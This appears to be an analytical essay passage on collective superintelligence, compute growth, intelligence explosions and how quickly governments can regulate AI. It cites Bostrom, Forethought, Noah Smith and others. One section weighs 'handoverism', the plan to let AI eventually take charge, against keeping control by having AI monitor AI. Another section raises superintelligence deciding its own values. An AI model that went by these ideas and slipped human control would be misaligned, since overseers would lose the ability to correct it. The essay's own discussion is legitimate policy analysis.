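| Bostrom's 1998 definition | Probably not, if the copies work together like a company |

Under the definition in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, a system must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general fields. In 1998, Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does. For example, you cannot have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. You could talk to one of the million copies, but that would be talking to one worker, not the whole workforce.

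The difference between more workers and faster ones also matters in practice. If a project would take one person ten years, and half of the work can be shared out but the other half has to be done in order, a million people could finish it in about five years. One worker at ten times human speed could finish it in one year, and a million such workers in about six months.

Neither a law against quality superintelligence nor a limit on training would make these workers illegal, since the company can add copies by running the same model on more chips. If the world's stock of AI compute kept doubling every seven months, as it has since 2022, a million copies could become about 35 million within three years, even if nobody improved the model. Governments that wanted to prevent a collective superintelligence would have to limit how many copies people run.

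Even a workforce that was not superintelligent might create something that was. Bostrom thought that the three forms of superintelligence are directly good at different tasks, but that any of them could eventually build the others, which *Superintelligence 5* calls having the same "indirect reach". Ordinary human researchers may also be able to build superintelligence eventually, but ten million extra worker-years each year would get them there sooner unless experiments or a shortage of good ideas held up the research.

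The company could also afford the research. If customers paid $20,000 for each worker-year, it would take in $200 billion a year, and a quarter of that would give it a $50 billion research budget. It would have a reason to spend the money as long as smarter AI sold for more than extra copies of the existing model. A drug company or an army might pay a great deal for smarter AI, even if an accounting firm may not need it. Competition could push the price down until little was left for research. Even then, customers would be paying for more chips, and many chips that run AI workers can also help train later models.

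Wide use could instead help people build institutions able to restrain AI. In what Forethought calls the "turbocharged economy", AI speeds up growth in many industries before any intelligence explosion, and people learn by trial and error how to manage AI agents of roughly human ability. By the time more capable AI is possible, society might be richer, know more about AI and be more willing to pay for safety. Forethought also thinks that AI built into how people find information and make decisions could make large-scale coordination easier, for example by giving governments better forecasts. It suggests speeding up uses like these so that they arrive before superintelligence.

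But Forethought admits that rapid growth could also leave many people unemployed, concentrate decisions in small elites, or provoke wars. AI companies earn revenue as soon as they have customers, while better institutions need someone to design and defend them. A government that depends on AI companies for taxes may be reluctant to restrict them. Wide use of AI therefore seems more likely to strengthen restraint if governments set limits before the industry becomes too valuable to confront.

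Mowshowitz doubts that people could build superintelligence and then keep control of it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, he argues that the alternatives he has seen to "handoverism", the plan to eventually let AI take charge, are either worse or would fail. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI and by keeping untrustworthy systems too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz objects that this would require capping the rate of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce.

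Mowshowitz considers every alternative hopeless except not building superintelligence, so his argument is a reason to try to stay with weaker AI. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon gave a reason to think this would be difficult. He wrote that betting on more powerful AI has been the best predictor of success for organisations, and that whatever their original goals, they end up helping it arrive sooner.

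Widespread use of AI weaker than superintelligence could last if further improvement became too difficult or expensive. It could also last if governments limited AI research and the number of AI copies in use, and kept tightening those limits as methods improved. Otherwise, it is probably a stage on the way to superintelligence, though it might be a long one.

### Does it matter whether there is an explosion?

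In November 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith argued that people should spend less time debating whether there will be an intelligence explosion. He thinks that if AI can set one off once it reaches a certain level, developers will reach that level whatever we do. Halving the pace of progress might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent the explosion. Smith believes people could arrange a slowdown if they were frightened enough, but he agrees with Vinge that they could not arrange a halt.

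He also doubts that safety research could keep up with an intelligence explosion. AI might speed up that research too, but then a superintelligence would be deciding its own values.

Smith is also unsure whether an explosion would be more dangerous than steady progress, or whether we could tell the difference. He points out that people do not call AI's recent leap in mathematics an explosion. He expects AI, at its present pace, to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

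Steady progress in AI could also have sudden economic effects. Smith argues that firms adopt a technology once it is useful enough to pay for itself, so productivity in each industry rises quickly and then levels off. Suppose an AI system saves a firm $100 on each set of accounts, but each serious mistake costs $2,000. If 6% of sets contain a serious mistake, mistakes cost an average of $120 per set, and the firm loses money by using the system. At 4%, they cost $80, and the firm comes out ahead. A small improvement could therefore change the decision of every similar firm at about the same time. This part of Smith's argument is strong, and it means that a transformation without superintelligence could still be abrupt for people in a particular occupation.

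His case against worrying about an explosion is weaker, because speed determines how much time people have to correct mistakes. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, similarly wrote in response to METR's report that how quickly progress accelerates determines how quickly the risks increase, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

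Suppose a government needs 18 months to notice a problem with AI and pass a law about it. If AI capability doubles every six months, AI becomes eight times as capable in that time. The law may be out of date when it passes, but legislators can amend it. Now suppose capability follows the runaway curve with s = 1.2, whose first doubling also takes six months. The seventh doubling ends after about 2.4 years. If the government's 18 months began then, AI would reach its physical limits before the law passed, unless slow training runs or experiments slowed AI's progress.

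This is also why a delay of a few years is more useful than Smith allows. If each law takes 18 months, five extra years are enough for three successive laws, with each new law correcting the faults of the last. A two-year delay is enough for only one, though that may still be much better than none.

The need for time applies to ordinary AI as well. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means responding quickly to unforeseen harms instead of relying on prediction or trying to prevent every harm. But resilience requires society to recover from one shock before the next arrives, which is possible only if AI does not change too quickly.

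Williams, a philosopher broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, argues that their best arguments show at most that change will be slower and smaller than believers in superintelligence expect, not that the believers are wrong about its direction. That is a good reason for sceptics to prepare for very capable AI, but the speed of change still matters. If human-level AI took 40 years to spread, a generation of workers could retire and schools could train the next one for different jobs, but two years would be too short for either.

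Extra time helps only if people find out what has gone wrong. When AI in wide use makes mistakes, customers complain, journalists investigate and victims go to court, but if the mistakes happen inside a few data centres, perhaps only the company that runs the AI will know.
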